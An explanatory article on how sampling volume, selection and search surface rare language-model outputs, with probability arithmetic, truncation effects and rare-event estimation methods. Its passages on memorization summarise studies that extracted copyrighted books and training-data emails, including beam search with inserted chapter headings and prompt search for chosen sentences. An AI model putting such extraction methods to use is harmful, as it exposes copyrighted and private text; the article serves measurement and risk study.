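# How Best-of-n Selection, Search and Deployment Volume Surface Rare Language Model Outputs

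## How a language model assigns probabilities to outputs

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to an enormous number of different responses, nearly all of them very improbable. Some of these improbable responses are important, such as a correct proof of a hard theorem or dangerous advice that the developer trained the model to withhold.

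If a developer reads a thousand responses before release and never sees a particular output, that is weak evidence that it won't appear in use. As Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect events that nobody saw in development to become prominent in deployment. Whether a given output is one of them depends on its probability, the number of responses, and whether a person or program selects among those responses.

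### From tokens to whole responses

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, often three or four characters long. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and computing new probabilities for the next position, until a special token that ends the response is drawn.

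Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has 0.95 and "that" about 4 in 100 million, while at 10 the four words are nearly level. The likeliest word roughly doubled between temperature 1 and 0.1; the least likely one lost a factor of two million. Rare outputs are far more sensitive to this setting than common ones, so a quoted probability means little without its temperature. (Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens altogether, which the next section takes up.)

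At temperature 0, a model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This should give the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a Qwen3 model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The responses differed because server load changes the number of requests in a batch, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. With that order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

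The base distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs for a prompt, at a stated temperature, before any selection. The probability of a whole response in it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt $x$ and all the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 as the first token and "the" a probability of 0.77 as the next, the pair has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This product shrinks exponentially as the response gets longer. A 200-token response whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 1/2 has a probability of $2^{-200}$, or about $10^{-60}$.

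In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, which they call the branching factor. A factor of 2 corresponds to an average probability of 1/2. On science and mathematics exam questions, six models from the Llama family had factors between 1.23 and 1.35. On short stories, one model had a factor of 4.05 before fine-tuning and about 2.2 after it. The probability of generating the exact string of a typical 200-token response is near $10^{-18}$ at a factor of 1.23 and about $10^{-121}$ at a factor of 4.05.

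Text that a model has memorized is an exception. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. The model produced the next 50 tokens exactly with probability 16.2%, an average of about 96% per token. Greedy decoding still missed the passage, because the 37th token of the continuation was only the second most probable at its position. It chose the most probable token there instead and did not return to the passage.

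### From one string to an output class

Almost every long string has a negligible probability, so it is usually more useful to ask for the probability of a set of strings than of a single one. For example, a model could word a proof of a theorem, or a piece of dangerous advice, in a vast number of ways. An output class is a set of outputs that count as the same for the question at hand, and its base probability is the probability that one sample from the base distribution falls in it.

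The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which all mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how wordings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one idea between them, so anyone who checks only one wording can underestimate the probability of a correct answer.

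The summed probability of a class can be far higher than the probabilities of its individual strings. A class of $10^{54}$ strings that average $10^{-60}$ each has a base probability of $10^{-6}$. Two interchangeable options at each of 180 positions in a 200-position string are enough to produce a class that large, since they give $2^{180} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{54}$ strings.

The probability of a class of outputs depends on which outputs we choose to include in it. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The automatic clustering counted these as two meanings, though either answer would do for most purposes. Two people may therefore disagree about a base probability only because they defined the class differently.

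A rare class can also contain fairly probable strings. Dorman and colleagues searched a small model of children's stories for completions that are very hard to read. The extreme cases were rare as a group, but some had high probabilities individually because they repeated one syllable ("ru") dozens of times, and each repetition made the next more likely. An ordinary story can be less probable than one of these completions, even though ordinary stories as a class are far more probable.

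### Rare among responses and rare among prompts

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability as the chance that one response to a fixed query shows a given behavior, and they examine how this chance varies across queries. The probability of the behavior across all traffic is the average of these elicitation probabilities, and very different distributions can have the same average.

A behavior can have an average elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ across a million equally common prompts in very different ways. Every prompt might produce it with probability one in a million, or a single prompt might produce it every time and the rest never. A test on a thousand random prompts would almost certainly miss the behavior in either case. In the first case, anyone could find it by sampling from any one prompt enough times. In the second, a million samples from any other prompt would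 not produce the behavior, but a user who happened on the right prompt would see it immediately and could repeat it or share the prompt.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that are rare only because few inputs produce them. They ran small models at temperature 0, so the input alone determined whether the model produced the target token. To measure how rare the targets were, they ran about four billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type, and kept targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. In real deployments, both the choice of prompt and random sampling can make an output rare. Jones and colleagues found many queries with small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including some that the model refused to answer most of the time. The few queries with the highest probabilities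 often accounted for much of the risk.

### The chance of at least one case

If one sample falls in the class with probability $p$, it misses with probability $1-p$. Then $N$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one case is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

which for small $p$ is very close to $1-e^{-pN}$. To reach a chance $c$ of at least one case, one needs $N = \ln(1-c)/\ln(1-p)$ samples. For the memorized passage with its 16.2%, 17 samples give a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed chances matched the calculated ones.

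The running example is an output class with a base probability of one in a million, $p = 10^{-6}$. The arithmetic is the same whether the output is desirable, such as a correct proof, or a failure.

| Samples | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
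| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

People tend to get the row for a million samples wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the usual rule that one expects one hit per $1/p$ ordinary samples. This is correct as an average, but when $p$ is one in a million, 37% of runs of a million samples contain no hits.

In the opening question $p$ is unknown, so the formula has to be used to infer it from the test result. A class with a probability of 0.3% would still produce no cases in a test of a thousand responses about 5% of the time. A test with no cases is therefore good evidence against probabilities much above 0.3%, but almost no evidence about where the probability lies below that. Over a million responses in use, probabilities in that lower range would produce anywhere from no cases to about 3,000.

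The samples in use also come from many prompts. For $N$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$ and one response each, Jones and colleagues replace the power with a product:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

When all the $p_i$ are small, the chance of at least one case depends almost entirely on their sum. It can therefore be high even when no single query is likely to produce a case, as Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. This is true in the limit for any fixed probability $p$ above zero, but the number of queries needed to get close to certainty depends entirely on $p$.

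### What selection and search do to the probabilities

Rare outputs can surface through volume, selection or stepwise search. With volume, the base distribution stays the same, but the model samples from it so often that a one-in-a-million response turns up. Selection and stepwise search need a scorer, which is anything that ranks or accepts outputs, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker, a second model trained to predict human ratings, or a person. In selection, the model generates many complete responses, and the user sees only the one the scorer picks. In stepwise search, the scorer evaluates partial responses as the model generates them, and the search concentrates on the promising ones.

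Selection and search replace the base distribution with a new one. Amplification is the factor by which they raise the probability of an output or a class. The class in the running example has a base probability of one in a million, so a procedure that returns a member of it half the time has an amplification of 500,000. A later section covers how much amplification selection among complete responses can achieve.

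Amplification describes one output or class. For the change in the distribution as a whole, the standard measure is the KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). For each output one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability $q$ and its base probability $p$, and then averages over outputs drawn from the new distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

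The divergence is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2 each and a filter lets only "yes" through, the probability of "yes" rises from 1/2 to 1, a ratio of 2. The divergence is then $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

In the running example, a filter that passes only members of the class, without changing their relative frequencies, makes each of them a million times more likely. The divergence is $\ln 10^6$, about 13.8 nats or 20 bits. If only half the outputs come from the class and the other half follow the old distribution, the divergence is 6.2 nats, because the average now includes many outputs whose probability has halved. If a procedure raises the probability of the class from one in a million to one in a thousand and preserves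 relative frequencies within and outside it, the divergence is only 0.006 nats, so a distribution can stay very close to the base by this measure even when a rare class becomes a thousand times more likely.

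## When a non-zero probability can be reached in practice

An output is reachable if someone is likely to obtain and recognize it within a stated number of samples. This is a much stronger condition than having a probability above zero, because a string with a positive probability can take longer to appear than the universe has existed. The software around a model also often gives continuations a probability of exactly zero. Heavy use therefore does not guarantee that a model will eventually produce a particular output.

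### Truncation and exact zeros

Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step, so it is also positive, though hardware may round the smallest values to zero. If the software samples from these probabilities unchanged, the model can produce any text.

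Deployed software often drops the least likely tokens before sampling, which is called truncation. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes two widely used forms. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and greedy decoding is the case where k = 1. Top-p, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, a chosen threshold unrelated to the base probability. Both methods set the probabilities of all other tokens to exactly zero and scale up those of the kept tokens so that they sum to 1. In the earlier four-word example, top-k with k = 2 removes "your" and "that" and leaves "all" with 0.57 and "the" with 0.43.

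*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes a case where truncation removes good English. After the words "My name", OpenAI's GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. With top-p set to 0.95, "is" meets the threshold alone, so the sampler drops every other word, including "was". Someone sampling from the full distribution would get a word other than "is" about once in 25 tries. With truncation, "My name was Anna" never appears after that prompt, however many samples one draws.

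A response has zero probability if any of its tokens is excluded, so longer responses are more likely to be ruled out. Suppose truncation removes 1% of the probability at each step. Of the 200-token responses that the full distribution would produce, only $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, contain no excluded token. An output class is harder to eliminate, because every string in it must contain an excluded token. For example, "My name is Beth now, but it used to be Anna" conveys much the same thing and begins with the permitted word. Strings made entirely of permitted tokens become more probable, because truncation raises the probabilities of those tokens.

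Developers have good reason to truncate, because softmax gives every token a non-zero probability, even where no writer would use it, and a long response offers many chances to draw such a token. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson and Koller (2023) proved that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token could occur in the language. They also showed that any such threshold discards some legitimate tokens.

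Products can also block outputs after the model generates them. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that services such as ChatGPT and Claude process prompts and filter outputs, so users may never see a text that the model would produce. An estimate for a product must therefore account for its truncation settings and filters as well as its temperature.

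### Sampling budgets and the typing monkeys

If nothing sets an output's probability to zero, the model will eventually produce it given unlimited samples. The table gives the chance that the output appears at least once in a finite number of samples.

| Base probability | 1,000 samples | 1 million samples | 1 trillion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 63% | practically certain | practically certain |
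| $10^{-6}$ (running example) | 0.1% | 63% | practically certain |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 63% |
| $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-18}$ |

For small probabilities, the chance of seeing an output at least once depends only on the expected number of cases, which is the base probability times the number of samples. The chance is 1% when that number is 0.01 and 99% when it is 4.6, a 460-fold increase. Rough estimates can therefore be useful. An estimate of $10^{-30}$ could be a billion times too low and still correctly predict that a trillion samples won't produce the output. If the true probability is near $10^{-12}$, however, underestimating it by a factor of 100 reverses the answer for the same number of samples.

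At a thousand samples a second, drawing a trillion samples takes about 32 years. Popular services reach a trillion much sooner, based on the worldwide message counts in a later section. An output with probability $10^{-30}$ would appear on average once every 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, even at a trillion samples a second.

The typing monkeys problem is the limiting case of this kind of waiting. A monkey pressing keys at random forever would almost surely type the complete works of Shakespeare. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) asked what happens in finite time. They assumed a keyboard with 30 keys, one keystroke a second, a constant population of 200,000 chimpanzees and $10^{100}$ years until the heat death of the universe. With 30 keys, a given string of $L$ characters takes about $30^L$ keystrokes on average.

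One chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in a working life of a billion seconds. The whole chimpanzee population would almost certainly type "I chimp, therefore I am" before the universe ends, though its chance of doing so within a single generation is only $2 \times 10^{-20}$. Its chance of typing the children's book *Curious George*, which has around 1,800 words, before the universe ends is about $6 \times 10^{-15{,}043}$. The expected number of keystrokes needed to type all of Shakespeare has more than seven million digits.

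These assumptions allow about $6 \times 10^{112}$ keystrokes, enough to produce a given string of about 76 characters, or roughly one line of print. Thirty times as many chimpanzees would add one character. The number of keystrokes needed grows exponentially with the length of the string, so more typing helps very little if the typist doesn't know the text.

Fifty random draws from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens match a given 50-token passage with a probability of about $10^{-225}$. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely Meta's Llama models are to continue a novel published after their training with its exact next 50 tokens. Apart from stock text such as the copyright notice, only one of about 62,000 passages had a probability above $10^{-16}$, and none reached $10^{-15}$. The models' knowledge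 of English raises the probability by some 200 orders of magnitude over random draws, but a trillion samples would still be very unlikely to produce any one of these passages word for word. The models would be far more likely to describe the same events in other words, because there are many ways to do so.

### Targets far from the base distribution

Sometimes the goal is a whole new distribution of outputs, such as the responses that a more careful writer would give. Importance sampling estimates averages under such a target distribution $\nu$ using samples from another distribution $\mu$. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under $\nu$ to its probability under $\mu$. Weighting can't add outputs that were never sampled, so the method fails if the samples don't contain the outputs that are likely under $\nu$.

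Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence in nats:

$$n \approx e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu \,\|\, \mu)}$$

The approximation is good when the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average for most outputs of the target. If $L$ is that average (the divergence itself) and $s$ is the typical spread around it, about $e^{L+O(s)}$ samples are enough and $e^{L-O(s)}$ are too few. For example, if the base is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin with a 90% chance of heads, the divergence is 36.8 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula then gives around $10^{16}$ samples, give or take a factor of several hundred.

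For text, the divergence adds up from token to token. A target that differs from the base by an average of 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats away after 200 tokens, which calls for about 500 million samples. At 0.5 nats per token it is 100 nats away and calls for about $10^{43}$. A moderate, consistent preference at every token is thus enough to put typical responses of the target far beyond any budget of complete samples. (Stepwise search gets round this by selecting along the way, as a later section explains.)

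In the running example, a filter that passes only members of the one-in-a-million class has a divergence of 13.8 nats, and $e^{13.8}$ is about a million, so the rule agrees with the count of $1/p$. The rule breaks down for a mixture in which half the outputs come from the class and half follow the old distribution. That divergence is 6.2 nats, so the rule suggests about 500 samples, but 500 samples from the base have only a 0.05% chance of containing a member of the class. The rule fails here because the divergence is an average of log-ratios, and no output has a log-ratio close to that average.

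Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found an exact condition that also covers such cases. The estimate converges to the true value if and only if the number of samples becomes much larger than the probability ratio at nearly every output drawn from the target. In the mixture, half the outputs have a ratio of 500,000, so well over 500,000 samples are needed. Judging whether a target is within reach therefore requires the ratio for the outputs that matter, not only the KL divergence. Beh and colleagues also showed that ordinary sampling measures a small probability reliably only when the expected number of cases is large, so a budget of $1/p$ samples may well turn up one case but is too small to estimate $p$.

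### How prompts change the base probability

A user who wants an unlikely output can change the prompt instead of sampling repeatedly from the same distribution. The new prompt can raise the output's probability from negligible to nearly 1.

The extreme case is a prompt that contains a text and asks the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were new to it, and the model reproduced both kinds at equal rates. If a passage has a probability of $10^{-21}$ when it isn't in the prompt, a prompt that makes it nearly certain raises its probability by a factor of about $10^{21}$, or about 70 bits. The user supplied those 70 bits by typing in the passage, so the result is not evidence that the model would produce it for someone who hadn't.

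A prompt can also be shorter than the text it produces. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a search procedure that adjusts a prompt until the model outputs a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Here too, someone had to know the sentence before searching for the prompt.

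Ordinary context can make an output much more likely without containing it. Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B excerpts from Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, which was in its training data. With 50 tokens of the preceding text as the prompt, passages that the model would reproduce exactly at least once in a thousand tries covered about 12.5% of the book. With 800 tokens, they covered nearly 80%. Context can presumably also restore words that the sampler would otherwise truncate. The sampler dropped "was" after "My name" alone, but "was" is a natural continuation of "Before the wedding, my name".

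The budget table therefore applies to a single prompt, or to an average over the prompts people actually use. Suppose an output has a probability of $10^{-30}$ for almost every prompt but 50% for one prompt, which makes up a billionth of all queries. A trillion queries would then produce about 500 cases, although one would expect none from the table's last row. People also look for such prompts and share them, as a later section describes, so the fraction of queries that use them can grow.

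### Memorized text as a measured case

Memorized text is the best-measured example of a long string that would almost never appear by chance but that a model produces often. Researchers can compute its probability without sampling by running the known text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works as well for a probability of $10^{-27}$ as for one of 10%.

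Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent queries with its beginning produce the exact continuation at least once with probability $p$ or more. Their $p$ is the previous section's $c$, and the formula there gives the number of queries needed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

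Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pythia models would reproduce text from 10,000 Enron emails in their training data. They used the first 50 tokens of each email as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the targets with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. When they sampled from the top 40 tokens and increased the number of queries, the shares rose to ceilings of 9.04% and 16.07%. A ceiling is to be expected with this truncation, because a target has zero probability if any of its tokens is excluded. With few queries, sampling did worse than greedy decoding. For 99.9% confidence on each target, it took more than 169 queries to match the greedy rate of Pythia 2.8B.

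Emails that the model had not seen served as a control. With 500,000 queries per email, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing any given email in 4.4% of the Enron targets, but in only 0.3% of the unseen ones. Chance alone therefore does not explain the matches found with large query budgets.

In the 2025 study of whole books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of 10 characters. At each position, they computed the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50 when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at temperature 1. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

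An average over many targets is a poor guide to how likely a model is to produce a particular one. Most models had memorized very little of most books, and only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages had a probability of at least 0.1% with Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the same model had memorized practically all of *1984* and nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the *Harry Potter* book, and passages with at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel that was also in the training data, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%.

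The researchers also generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page *Harry Potter* book from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which extends several high-probability continuations at each step. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading to keep it going. After minor formatting adjustments, the copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that two of the four commercial models tested would continue a book when simply asked.

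Counting only exact matches can greatly underestimate the probability of the output class that matters. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation 14.3% of the time. Adding two near-identical versions brings the total to 35.8%. In some other cases, the exact wording had a probability of 0 while close variants together had more than 85%. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, counting near matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

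A model can also have memorized a passage that is too improbable for anyone to ever obtain by sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, the most probable passage in each newer book had a probability between roughly $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. If a passage in the older book is more probable than that, it is evidence of memorization, because the author's style and the general predictability of English can't explain it. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a 95% chance of producing a passage with probability $10^{-21}$ requires about $3 \times 10^{21}$ queries, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

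They therefore propose to call memorized text extractable only if it also appears within a realistic query budget. At an example budget of 100,000 queries per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if a match can include up to five token edits. Repeated sampling at that budget does not reach more than four-fifths of the text the model had memorized word for word. The passages it does reach are many orders of magnitude more probable than anything in the newer books, which is evidence against the claim that extracted text is just the luck of random typing.

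### Recognizing the output

A rare output among a million others is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues made this point in 2025 about their own threshold of 0.1%. At that rate, a would-be book pirate might need a thousand tries for each passage and couldn't tell from the responses which one was the true text. But Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can check a phone number or credit card number by outside means, so a success after many attempts can be as damaging as one on the first try.

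An output as rare as the running example, with a base probability of one in a million, can be harder to recognize than to produce. Suppose the class is the correct proofs of some theorem. Three million samples contain about three of them on average. A mathematician who spent one minute on each sample would need 50,000 hours to check them all. A program that accepts every correct proof but also one wrong proof in 10,000 would accept about 300 wrong proofs along with the three correct ones. For most of the accepted proofs to be correct, the program's false acceptance rate must be below one in a million. A formal proof checker can meet that standard, but a reader judging whether a proof looks convincing almost certainly can't.

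Some outputs do harm without any scorer or person recognizing them as failures, such as advice to take a wrong dose, which a patient follows. The developer still needs a way to recognize these errors, because otherwise they may recur for years without being counted.

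## Estimating probabilities too small to observe by sampling

A developer who never sees an output in testing, even with a reliable way to recognize it, learns only that its probability is below some limit. To estimate how far below, the developer has to make the output more common in a controlled way and then correct the estimate for that change. Several groups have adapted methods from physics and statistics to do this for language models. Their results are encouraging for small models and simple events, but much harder to check for the outputs people worry about most.

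### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer draws $m$ independent responses and none of them falls in the output class. If the class has base probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^m$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^m = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $m \ln(1-p) = -\ln 20 \approx -3.00$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

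$$p \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For $m = 1{,}000$ it gives the 0.3% mentioned in the first section; the exact value is 0.2991%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

An upper limit on the probability of a class of outputs holds only for the prompts and temperature used in the test. Showing that a class is rarer than one in a million takes three million responses with none from that class. If the true probability is one in ten million, a test of that size still produces at least one about a quarter of the time, and the developer then needs a longer test to establish the same limit.

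Estimating a probability takes more samples than putting an upper bound on it. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of times the event occurs, so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. That means 100 million samples for the running example and about $10^{11}$ for an event with probability $10^{-9}$. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* also gives the latter figure.

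### Importance sampling

The previous section used importance sampling to estimate averages under a distant target distribution. To measure a rare event, the base distribution $P$ becomes the target, and the researcher picks an altered distribution $Q$ in which the event is common. One draws $n$ responses from $Q$, checks which of them fall in the class, and gives each case a weight equal to its probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. Responses outside the class count as zero. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by $n$:

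$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if response $y_i$ is in the class and 0 otherwise.

In this example, responses that recommend a dangerous dose together have a base probability of one in a million. Some give the dose in milligrams and others in tablets. The table compares two altered models that a researcher might sample from. For simplicity, all responses in a row have the same weight.

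| Form of the advice | Base probability | Good altered model | Poor altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milligrams | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10% | 50% |
| Tablets | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 40% | 0.001% |

With the good altered model, both forms have a weight of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A hundred samples contain about 50 cases, so the estimate is about $50 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 100 = 10^{-6}$, which is correct. Its typical error is 10%. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 100 million samples to reach the same error.

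The poor altered model also produces the event half the time, but almost always in milligrams, each with a weight of $4 \times 10^{-7}$. In 999 out of 1,000 runs of 100 samples, no response gives advice in tablets, and the estimate comes out near $2 \times 10^{-7}$, five times too low. In the remaining run, one response in tablets, with a weight of 0.08, raises the estimate to $8 \times 10^{-4}$, 800 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, unless the altered model never mentions tablets.

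A typical bad run looks the same to the researcher as a perfect one. In both, half the samples are cases of the event and their weights are all equal. *Iterative Unalignment* makes the same point about the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, which falls when a few samples carry most of the weight but doesn't show whether the samples are missing a form of the event.

Long texts make this harder, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

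### First tests on single tokens

Wu and Hilton started this line of work on language models by estimating the probability that a random input makes the model produce one particular target token. They drew inputs from eight distributions, including random Spanish words and "He screamed:" followed by fragments in capitals. Their models had one, two and four layers, whereas large models have dozens. Each method could use about 65,000 model runs per target, so even the most common targets, with a probability of $10^{-5}$, would appear less than once on average in that many ordinary samples.

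Two of the four methods use importance sampling, altering the inputs instead of the responses. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling works out how much each possible input token tends to raise the target's logit and makes the helpful tokens more common, treating each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs where the target's logit is high, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

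The other two methods need no examples of the event because they extrapolate from activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its logits. Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap shrinks to zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently.

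Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. The first row shows the best constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling because sampling would usually find nothing.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
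|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and the random walk overtook the simpler method as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. But the gains are modest. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 to one 5 times too low or 36 times too high.

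They are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example of the event. They illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is an early attempt at this kind of reasoning. More samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and it remained less accurate than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was at fault.

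### Underestimates and overestimates

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu returned to the same models and targets and criticized how the estimates had been scored. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had first passed every method's estimates through a correction fitted to the true probabilities. That correction can't be fitted when the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

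Without the correction, both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, because none of the inputs they sampled produced the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets.

Parulekar and Liu also added a method based on splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to having the highest logit. It discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, perturbs the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passes in each of six rounds, the estimated probability is $10^{-6}$.

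When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. For someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to tolerate, a method that tends to overestimate may well be the better choice, though it will also raise more false alarms.

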